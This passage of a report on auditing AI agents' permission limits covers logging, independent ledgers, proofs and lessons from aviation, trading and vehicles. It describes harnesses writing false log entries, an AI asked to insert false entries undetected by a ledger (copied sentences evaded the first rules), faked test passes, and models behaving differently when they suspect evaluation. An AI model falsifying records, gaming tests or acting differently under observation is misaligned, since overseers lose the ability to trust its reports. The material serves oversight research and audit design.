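Both sets of rules favour changes that the maker has foreseen. Under the EU definition, however, somebody has to judge each unforeseen change after the first assessment, and providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The FDA reviews the range of changes and the tests in advance. The FDA's approach seems better for numerical limits, because a range is easy to state and software can check whether a new value falls within it.

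The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act and is not a medical device, but both tests can still be tried on it. Suppose the retailer raises the limit per order from £100 to £150. If it changes the setting before revising its statement, a £140 refund falls outside S and the certificate is false. The retailer should therefore revise the statement before raising a limit and after lowering one.

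Raising the limit doesn't change the agent's purpose, so under the EU test an unforeseen increase is substantial only if it affects compliance. That might depend on whether the retailer had relied on the £100 limit to keep risks acceptable. Under an American-style plan, the retailer could have declared in advance that the limit may rise to £200 while the daily limit stays at £5,000. It could also have proved that the harness enforces whatever limit the policy file contains. Raising the limit to £150 would then require a new attestation that includes the policy file, but no new proof. The agent could still lose at most £5,000 a day, though a dishonest customer could take £50 more on one order.

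Suppose the retailer adds an email tool that lets the agent write to couriers at addresses the model chooses. The old proof does not cover these emails, and the agent could send a customer's order history to a stranger. The change is probably substantial under the EU test, because it affects security and arguably extends the agent's purpose to dealing with other companies. An American-style plan would cover the change only if the plan had described this tool and how the retailer would test it. A general statement that the retailer "may add communication tools" would be too vague for a reviewer to approve.

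A new email tool might instead do exactly what the old one did and send email only to the address on file. The agent's purpose and stated envelope would stay the same, so the retailer could reasonably decide that the change was not substantial. A permissions certificate should still lapse, because the tool has new code and a new credential, and nobody has checked whether it can send email to any other address.

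## Which records would show that the limits held?

A certificate can stay in force after one of its assumptions has failed, for example if somebody has copied the payment key. A regulator may therefore also want records of what happened, but records of the exercised permissions, U, cannot show what the software would have refused.

Most operators can produce a log that the agent's own harness wrote. How much this log proves depends on exactly what the operator claims and who else recorded the same events.

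### Turning a statement into a checkable claim

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, each with a named writer and available to the auditor
- the rule for reaching a verdict

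The definition adapts the checks that accountants make before they agree to verify an organisation's statement. "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition, because it names no policy and no records that would show whether the claim is true. Fixing the rule in advance also stops an operator from deciding, after seeing a bad month's log, that goodwill payments don't count as refunds.

The rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that one covered action broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as an approval, this verdict also requires the record that should contain it to be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every covered action, and each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to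 name the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". It doesn't say what counts as approval, or whether one approval can cover several emails. The checkable version is:

In March 2026, whenever the agent emailed an attachment to anyone outside the firm, the email complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

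P-7 requires a grant for each of these emails. A grant is a permission issued and recorded by an authorization server, a program outside the agent's control. Under P-7, it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The agent, the authorization server and the firm's mail gateway each keep a log. Every external email passes through the gateway, which computes each attachment's hash independently.

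The checkable claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It would still be true if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email, with no attachment and no approval. A firm that receives a "supported" verdict should therefore publish the narrow claim instead of its broader statement.

### The email case in five states

| State | Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
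| A | The agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings do not show which emails the agent sent |
| B | All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separately written records match |
| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no matching grant | March claim contradicted | A confirmation is not a grant |
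| D | The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable | A grant may have existed |
| E | The agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have used the same account |

The press email refutes the claim even though the user may well have clicked "confirm". The agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, and P-7 requires a grant that the agent could not have written.

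The verdict on the press email also depends on how long a grant can last. If a grant lasts a month, somebody might have approved the email during the hour whose log the firm later lost, so the verdict would change to undecidable. If grants expire after an hour, the auditor needs the server's log only for the hour before each email. Short-lived grants therefore make breaches easier to establish, and they also limit the damage from a stolen token.

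Reporting the email in state D as a breach would be a mistake, because the approval may have been given even though the records don't show it. Zhao and colleagues treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and leave open who should bear the uncertainty. If an undecidable verdict had no consequences for the firm, the firm would have a reason to lose the logs of its worst months. A regulator could remove that incentive by penalising the loss of logs.

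### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Suppose an auditor of the refund agent receives nothing except the harness's log for one day. It lists two refunds, *a* and *b*, each below £100 and on a different order. At least two histories fit this log:

- The agent paid *a* and *b*.
- The agent paid *a*, *b* and a £900 refund, *c*, which the harness did not log.

A decision rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" for the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues prove that this applies to any two histories that leave identical records, if the claim holds in one and fails in the other. Three thousand more good refunds in the log would not help, since *c* could be missing from a long log just as easily.

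Now suppose the payment company's statement lists *c*. That entry shows that the £100 limit was broken, however many other records are missing, because the limit fails in every history that contains *c*. To support the claim that the limit held, the auditor has to rule out every history that contains a payment like *c*, which takes evidence about all the refunds.

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this argument, and a claim like the firm's cannot earn a "supported" verdict without them.

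The first is coverage, which means that something other than the agent's log has to rule out an unrecorded breach. The auditor usually compares the log with an independent record of every action, in both directions. If a payment is on the payment company's statement but not in the log, the log has omitted it. If it is only in the log, it may never have happened. A proof can also help. If attested software cannot pay more than £100 on an order, and no other program can use the payment credential, the history with the £900 refund is impossible. The auditor can then use the statement to test the claim that no other program can use the credential.

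The second condition is that when a policy requires a person's approval, the approval record must include the details that determine the action's effect. Suppose the retailer requires a manager to approve refunds above £50, and the agent pays £95 on an approval recorded only as "refund on order 1187". The manager may have approved £95, or may have approved £60 and the agent paid more. The records are the same in both cases, so the claim is undecidable. A person doesn't have to approve each action separately. Zhao and colleagues prefer approval of a defined batch, because people who face constant requests may start to accept whatever the machine proposes. Even a complete approval record can't show that the person understood what they approved.

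The third condition is that the auditor tests completeness separately from integrity. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = Hash(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so an outsider who has kept a recent hash will notice. But if the harness never writes an entry for *c*, the chain over the remaining entries is still valid. And if no outsider has kept a hash, the operator can rewrite the log and recompute the whole chain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that buyers who hear "tamper-proof logs" ask which record the agent does not write.

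#### How far the assumptions hold

The argument assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. If it could also invent actions, more histories would fit a given log, so the agent's own log would support even fewer conclusions. The finding against the press email would also be weaker. The gateway records which account sent that email, but people may share the account, and only the agent's own log entry links the email to the agent. Someone who could insert false entries could therefore blame the agent for an email they sent themselves. To guard against this, the gateway should also record which program sent each message.

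Zhao and colleagues also assume that independent writers are accurate and beyond the audited party's control. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. This separation is enough when a firm checks one of its own teams. But when a regulator audits the firm, the whole firm is the audited party, and a determined director might get both logs changed.

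The refund agent is easier to audit because another company moves the money, but that company's statement is independent evidence only of what the company knows first-hand. If the harness supplies the order numbers, it could assign three £90 refunds on one television to three different orders, and the statement would repeat the error. The three refunds will show up together if the payment company links each one to the customer's original card payment.

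Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder. But an agent that controls the user's browser might press the "approve" button itself. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe a safeguard in which the authorization server sends the request to the user's phone. The user approves or refuses it there, without exposing any credentials to the agent.

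### An experiment with false logs

A harness can leave things out of its log even if nobody intends to deceive. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outsider could detect such omissions. They first examined the code of 16 agent frameworks, using a language model that had to quote the relevant lines. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had a log that the framework itself wrote. A model from another company also found that none passed.

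The experiments used five harnesses for coding agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each worked on 14 programming tasks for up to seven minutes at a time. Separate software kept a ledger outside the harness, recording every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed.

In the central test, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false entries. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 false logs, while a comparison with the outside ledger flagged all of them. The hash chain was bound to miss them because aider computed it over entries that were already false. The ledger result is more informative, because the comparison could have failed if the two records had been hard to line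 up.

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. If a model sent SWE-agent several tool calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but left both the refusal and the request out of the saved log. This or a similar refusal happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so no action is missing from these logs, but an auditor counting how often an agent had tried to exceed its limits would have undercounted.

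Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to language models and people. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another model detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

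The ledger did much better on logs that its rules had not been written for.

| Test | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 after adding more |
| Runs with a third model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The third model gives the fairer figures, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions for the second after reading its logs.

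They also gave an AI model the comparison rules and the ledger, and in each of two rounds asked it to add one false entry to each of 50 logs without being detected. The original rules caught all 65 entries with newly written text, but passed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. Those rules checked only that the ledger contained such a sentence, so one ledger entry could match two log entries. The researchers changed one line after the first round, and the revised rules caught all 50 entries in the second. An auditor of refunds has to avoid the same mistake. If the payment statement shows two £60 refunds on one order and the harness's log shows one, a check that only looks for a matching log entry for each payment will miss the second refund.

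A record of conversations can also contain false results. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change any failing test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result then appeared in both the harness's log and the ledger's copy of the messages. The ledger also recorded the programs that ran, including the exit code a test program returns when it fails, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. For a permissions audit, the ledger's record of effects is more valuable than its record of messages, since a model's message that it refunded £40 is weak evidence of what the customer received.

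The operator in these experiments was honest, but the ledger would be weak evidence if a dishonest operator could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the third set of runs, and each one matched the ledger exactly. The study covers short coding tasks under one operator, and the items in its central test were a model's words, not payments. It is good evidence that comparing two records works, but it doesn't measure how often business agents keep false logs.

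### Recording the authority for each step

A complete list of payments does not show who allowed them. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that records a signed permission before every action. Rhodes and Kang work at AlphaBitCore, which built the prototype.

In this design, a contract lists what the agent may do and for how long. The model proposes an action, and a gateway signs a decision to allow or refuse it. Only a separate program, the effector, has the credentials to act. It must send details of the action to a recorder and receive a signed acknowledgement before acting. For the refund agent, the effector would be the payment program, and the record of a refund would exist before the money moved.

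Anyone with the record can then run five checks:

1. The gateway approved the job as a whole, under a contract then in force.
2. A signed approval came before every action with an outside effect, and covered that kind of action.
3. No recorded effect followed from a refused action.
4. The signatures and the hash chain are valid.
5. The stored inputs match their hashes, so that somebody can replay the run.

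Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often a record can pass all five checks although the system broke one of its guarantees:

probability ≤ (chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The cryptographic part is negligible. The other terms stand for failures of the installation. An action might go unrecorded (ε_tc), the run might depend on an undeclared input (ε_dep), or the recorder's clock might run backwards (ε_clock). Rhodes and Kang give no values for these terms, which depend on how well the operator manages its systems. But they show that no action can go unrecorded if the effector alone holds the credentials and always waits for the acknowledgement. A copied payment key breaks that condition, so an auditor still needs the payment company's statement, just as with a plain log.

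The theorem also assumes a single gateway and uncompromised signing keys for the gateway and the recorder. A retailer that held both keys could sign a false history that would pass every check. For a regulator to rely on the record, an organisation other than the retailer would have to run the recorder.

As written, the second check compares the *kind* of action with the approved scope. An approval for "refund" would cover £900 as well as £40, unless the operator defined the kind of action to include the amount. The record contains a hash of the action's inputs, but the check does not compare the amount with a limit.

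In tests, the checks rejected all of the many thousands of records in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered the history. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the design guaranteed this result, and that it confirms the mechanism works but does not establish that it is secure. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

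### What the draft standards ask for

Kasselman and colleagues would require deployments to keep durable, tamper-evident audit logs. Each log has to cover at least these items:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action it requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
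- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

The list omits details that determine an action's effect, such as the amount of a refund. A log entry reading "refund, allowed, 14:32" would meet it, but an auditor could not use that entry to check the £100 limit. The list also does not require a second party to record the action. The draft is stronger on approvals. Under it, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the operator must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. The draft leaves each deployment to decide what its policies contain and what counts as compliance.

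An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. According to Zhao and colleagues, the new version has the same gap in its minimum fields. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Individual proposals try to fill in some of what is missing. The IETF draft *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) notes that Kasselman and colleagues define no signed record of the authorization decision itself, and proposes one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. This would make logs easier to compare, but a harness that omitted an action would still produce a valid chain.

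Two other drafts cover AI systems in general. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on logging, the organisation selects which events to log according to risk and justifies its criteria in the technical documentation. The logging component can be inside or outside the AI system, so an operator may choose an independent log writer, but the general requirements do not oblige it to. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes this standard as the technical foundation and the second draft, a European standard, as the link to the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. The international standard had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026.

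The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain alone does not make a log meet that definition, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' third condition. Yet the draft also defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from the logs that the system itself generates. An action missing from those logs cannot be reconstructed from them.

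Zhao and colleagues propose that standards require each deployment to name a second writer of records for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. This would be a modest addition for payments and email, where a payment company or mail gateway usually keeps a record already. It would be harder for an agent that edits files on one employee's laptop.

### The privacy cost of a second record

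Keeping a second record also means keeping a second copy of people's data. The ledger in the *Hearsay* experiments contained every message to and from the model. For a refund agent, it would contain whole conversations with customers, including one customer's explanation that she is returning a blood-pressure monitor because her husband has died. The replay that Rhodes and Kang describe also requires storing whatever the agent read. They estimate that for an agent with long inputs, this might add 10 to 100 times the size of the event record.

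An auditor can check most limits with much less data. Testing the £100 limit requires the amount and time of each refund and a reference to the original payment, but not names or conversations. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule uses, with limits on who may read it and for how long. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log identifiers or hashes instead of full access tokens. Hashes protect email addresses less well than tokens, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the hash also depends on a secret key.

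Deleting data early can make it impossible to answer a later question. A retailer that kept only amounts could not prove what its agent had told customers if they complained a year later that it had misled them about their legal rights. ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. CEN would require operators to keep logs long enough to identify and attribute any irreversible harm. A regulator can reduce the conflict between deleting data and keeping evidence by telling operators early which claims it intends to check. The retailer could then keep payment references for years and delete most conversations within weeks.

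## How do other industries check a declared limit?

Security certifiers, aviation authorities, financial regulators and vehicle licensing agencies have long had to check limits that companies declare for their own products. They differ most in what they require when a product changes. A regulator of AI agents can learn at least as much from their failures as from their rules.

### Common Criteria and the evaluated configuration

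Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The vendor states the limit in a document called the Security Target, which lists the product's exact version, the threats it should counter, its security functions, and the assumptions made about its surroundings. The vendor pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against the Security Target. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

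The evaluation assurance level (EAL) determines how much evidence the laboratory examines. Each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Official name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product against its specification and user guide |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design description and the vendor's own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Evidence of how much the tests cover, and of controls on development |
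| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design and source code for the security functions |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and design, with proof that they correspond |

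A higher level requires more evidence for the claims in the Security Target, but those claims may be modest. Even EAL7, the highest level, requires proofs only about the design, so the seL4 proof, which covers the program code, goes further.

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the version and settings that the laboratory examined, and customers often run something else. In 1995, under an older American scheme, Windows NT 3.5 earned a security rating as a computer with no network connection. Windows 2000 reached Common Criteria level EAL4 in 2002, but the requirements it met assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, interpreted those assumptions as advice not to connect the computer to the internet or use it for email.

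A retailer could get a similarly hollow certificate for its refund agent by assuming that customers never lie to the agent, or that no other program holds the payment key. A regulator should therefore read the assumptions before the assurance level. It could also write the requirements itself, which Common Criteria allows through protection profiles. These set the requirements for a whole class of product, so a vendor cannot choose easy ones.

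After changing a certified product, the vendor sends the certification body an analysis of the change's impact. The body extends the certificate if the change is minor and asks for a new evaluation if it is major. Evaluations commonly take many months, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest security fixes. A retailer that updates its agent every week would face that choice almost all the time.

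### Aircraft software and the place of proof

Aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. The manufacturer writes the requirements. The software is then assigned one of five levels based on the worst consequence a failure could have, from A (a crash) to E (no effect on safety). For 30 of Level A's 71 objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. Engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or people it authorises, review the evidence.

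Much of that evidence is traceability, meaning that the manufacturer links every requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody implemented, or backward to find code that no requirement covers. The refund agent's £100 limit exists only in the model's instructions, so following the links forward from it would lead to no code.

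Testers also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the retailer's repaired harness pays a refund of amount a only if

(paid on this order) + a ≤ 100 and (paid today) + a ≤ 5,000.

Three attempts to refund £40 are enough:

| Already paid on this order | Already paid today | Order condition | Daily condition | Correct result |
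|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £1,000 | True | True | Pay |
| £80 | £1,000 | False | True | Refuse |
| £0 | £4,980 | True | False | Refuse |

A decision with n independent conditions can usually meet this standard with n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need 11 tests instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. But all three tests would pass even if the harness didn't count refunds in yen.

A proof can close such gaps, and a supplement to the standard, DO-333, allows manufacturers to replace some tests with proofs. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might fail. The manufacturer must justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must show that the property survives translation into the machine code that runs on the aircraft. Airbus had replaced some tests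 of small program units with proofs for the A380 before the supplement existed.

DO-333 still requires tests on the real hardware. The equivalent for the refund agent is a live attempt to refund £101 through the payment company, because a proof about the harness relies on assumptions about how that company behaves.

After a change, the manufacturer uses the links to find the affected requirements, code and tests, and repeats that part of the work. An operator could do the same for an enforcement point, which is ordinary code, but not for the model, because nobody can link a requirement to particular parameters among the model's billions.

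### Hard limits on automated trading

American stockbrokers use software that sends orders to exchanges faster than anyone can review them, and some let customers trade through their connection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), requires these brokers to limit the financial risk.

The broker chooses its own credit and capital limits. Its controls must block any order that would exceed those limits, or that looks like a mistake or a duplicate, before it reaches the market. The controls must also stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand certain regulatory controls to a client only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run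 them and is not trading for its own account.

The broker reviews its own controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply. Nobody outside the firm approves the controls in advance. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification.

#### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

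The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in a morning. The case did not involve a language model, but it is the closest precedent for an automated agent that lacked limits where they were needed.

Knight's order router took each customer order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the original. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

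In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

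Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they entered the router, but the fault was inside it. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the problem. One control capped the price of outgoing orders, but it did not apply to orders like these 212, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop an order. Its unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and did not display the limits. In a permissions audit, the $2 million limit would belong to C but not to E, like the fictional retailer's daily limit.

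Knight's staff had chances to step in. The system sent 97 automated emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg too.

Attestation would have shown that the eighth server was running different software from the rest. But after the removal, all eight would have matched an earlier approved release. The danger came from combining old code with a new meaning for the flag, so a certificate for the router also has to cover the messages other programs send it.

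Knight's paperwork was also deficient. In its compliance review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not look for missing ones. Its written description of the controls left out a whole trading group for months. In March 2012, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation. Knight paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

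The controls the rule already required would have stopped most of the loss, but nobody independent had checked whether Knight had them. A regulator that copies the rule for agents should also require an outsider to try, as a test, to send a forbidden action from just inside the last enforcement point.

### Where an automated vehicle may drive

An operational design domain is the area and conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. It is the closest thing in transport to a stated capability envelope. The operator identifies the conditions, according to San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA.

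California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) checks this declaration before it lets a company offer driverless rides. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to name the domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside it. The manufacturer must also either list conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as fog or construction zones, or explain how the vehicles would safely stop driving themselves. For most vehicles, the supporting evidence includes at least 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

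A company needs new approval to add a type of road or a geographic area, change its operating hours, remove a listed restriction, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Ordinary software updates are not on this list. Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, the permit is therefore tied mainly to what the vehicle may do, not to one version of its software.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is an example of how such a permit can fail and how a regulator can respond. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix in April and in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles, and resumed them later in the year.

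The incursions continued, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", which was based on repeated incursions after earlier corrective measures.

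Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent repair.

A company can enforce a geographic limit with a map, since software can compare the car's position with a boundary. To obey a ban on entering closed lanes, the car has to recognise cones, signs and workers that may have arrived an hour earlier. Compliance therefore depends on the system's skill, much as compliance with a ban on unjustified refunds depends on an agent's judgement. The DMV's order replaced the closed-lane limit with "no freeways", which a map can enforce. This is safer, but it also rules out the great majority of freeway trips, which pass no construction.

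Waymo also cites its overall record, which by its own analysis includes 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure may well be accurate, and it is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, but it cannot show that they stay within a particular limit, just as 3,000 correct refunds cannot show that the harness would block an excessive one.

A repair to a limit needs checking too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into whether an earlier Waymo software update worked. Waymo issued the update to make its cars wait behind school buses showing red lights, but most of the violations happened after the company announced that the repair was in place. An operator that reports a repaired refund limit should expect the auditor to send the £101 refund again.

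### Products that recognise the test

Laboratory testing is reliable only if a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does in use. Volkswagen deliberately installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the speed pattern, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers. The cars fully controlled their emissions during a test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

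Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen responded with a software recall. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars, found that emissions were still too high, and kept asking questions until Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

AI models can also notice signs of a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

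A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would have anyway, whereas Volkswagen's software cheated by detecting the test and changing what the car did. The 96% figure also doesn't show how well the model can detect tests, because it might be just as suspicious during real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separately examines whether models sabotage safety research and whether they can tell evaluation from deployment.

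There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and increasing that awareness reduced it. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, even without evidence that it cheated.

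Whether the model can detect a test matters much less in an audit of enforced permissions, because an auditor can call the refund tool directly and get a response from ordinary code. The greater risk is that the operator does what Volkswagen did and writes a harness that applies the £100 cap only to the auditor's test orders.

The auditor can do the equivalent of the road test by buying a kettle as an ordinary customer and trying to get too large a refund. A proof is a stronger defence because it has to cover every order, so it would fail on code that capped refunds only on test orders. Attestation could then confirm that the retailer was using the proven code with real customers.

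### Letting the manufacturer do the checking

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

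Boeing's early design limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, by 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees during flight testing. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA describing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

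The software did what its requirements specified, so tracing each requirement to its code would not have caught the problem. The requirements were wrong, because they let one sensor trigger a powerful response and depended on pilots diagnosing it within seconds. Similarly, a proof that an agent's harness enforces a £10,000 limit would pass even if the regulator had agreed to £100 and was never told about the increase.

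Regulators of agents will probably have to delegate too, since operators have the code and most of the engineers. Proofs make this safer in one respect, because a regulator can rerun the proof checker instead of trusting the person who wrote the proof. Someone still has to read the statement that the proof establishes, and that person should not work for the operator. If an operator widens a limit, it should also have to report the change directly to the people who approved the old one.

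### Which practices suit software that changes every week

Aircraft designs and certified firewalls stay the same long enough to justify a slow review, but agents and the outside tools they call often don't. The practices that suit agents are those whose evidence stays valid after an update or is easy to produce again.

| Practice | Does it carry over to agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A written list of claims and assumptions | Yes | It can stay the same through many software updates |
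| Requirements that a regulator writes for a whole class of product | Yes | One set can serve many operators, whatever versions they run |
| A laboratory evaluation of one version | Rarely | The operator may replace the version before the laboratory finishes |
| Links from each requirement to code and tests | For the harness and tools only | Nobody can trace a requirement through a model's parameters |
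| Proof in place of some tests | Yes, for precise limits | A computer can recheck the proof for each new version, though live tests remain necessary |
| A hard limit applied before each action | Yes | It works the same way after a change of model |
| Annual review and executive certification | Partly | It makes a named person responsible, but Knight's certificate was less than five months old when its router failed |
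| A permit tied to the declared domain | Yes, with a check on each release | Updates can go ahead without a new permit, but any of them might break a limit |
| A long record of test miles | Weakly | A new model or a determined attacker can make past behaviour a poor guide |
| An order that narrows the domain after incidents | Partly | It can stop a recurring fault, but the DMV took six days after the Burlingame incursion and Knight lost its money in 45 minutes |
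| Checks by the manufacturer's own staff | Only with independent tests | The operator can change a limit faster than a regulator can notice |

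## Can a safety case join the evidence into one argument?

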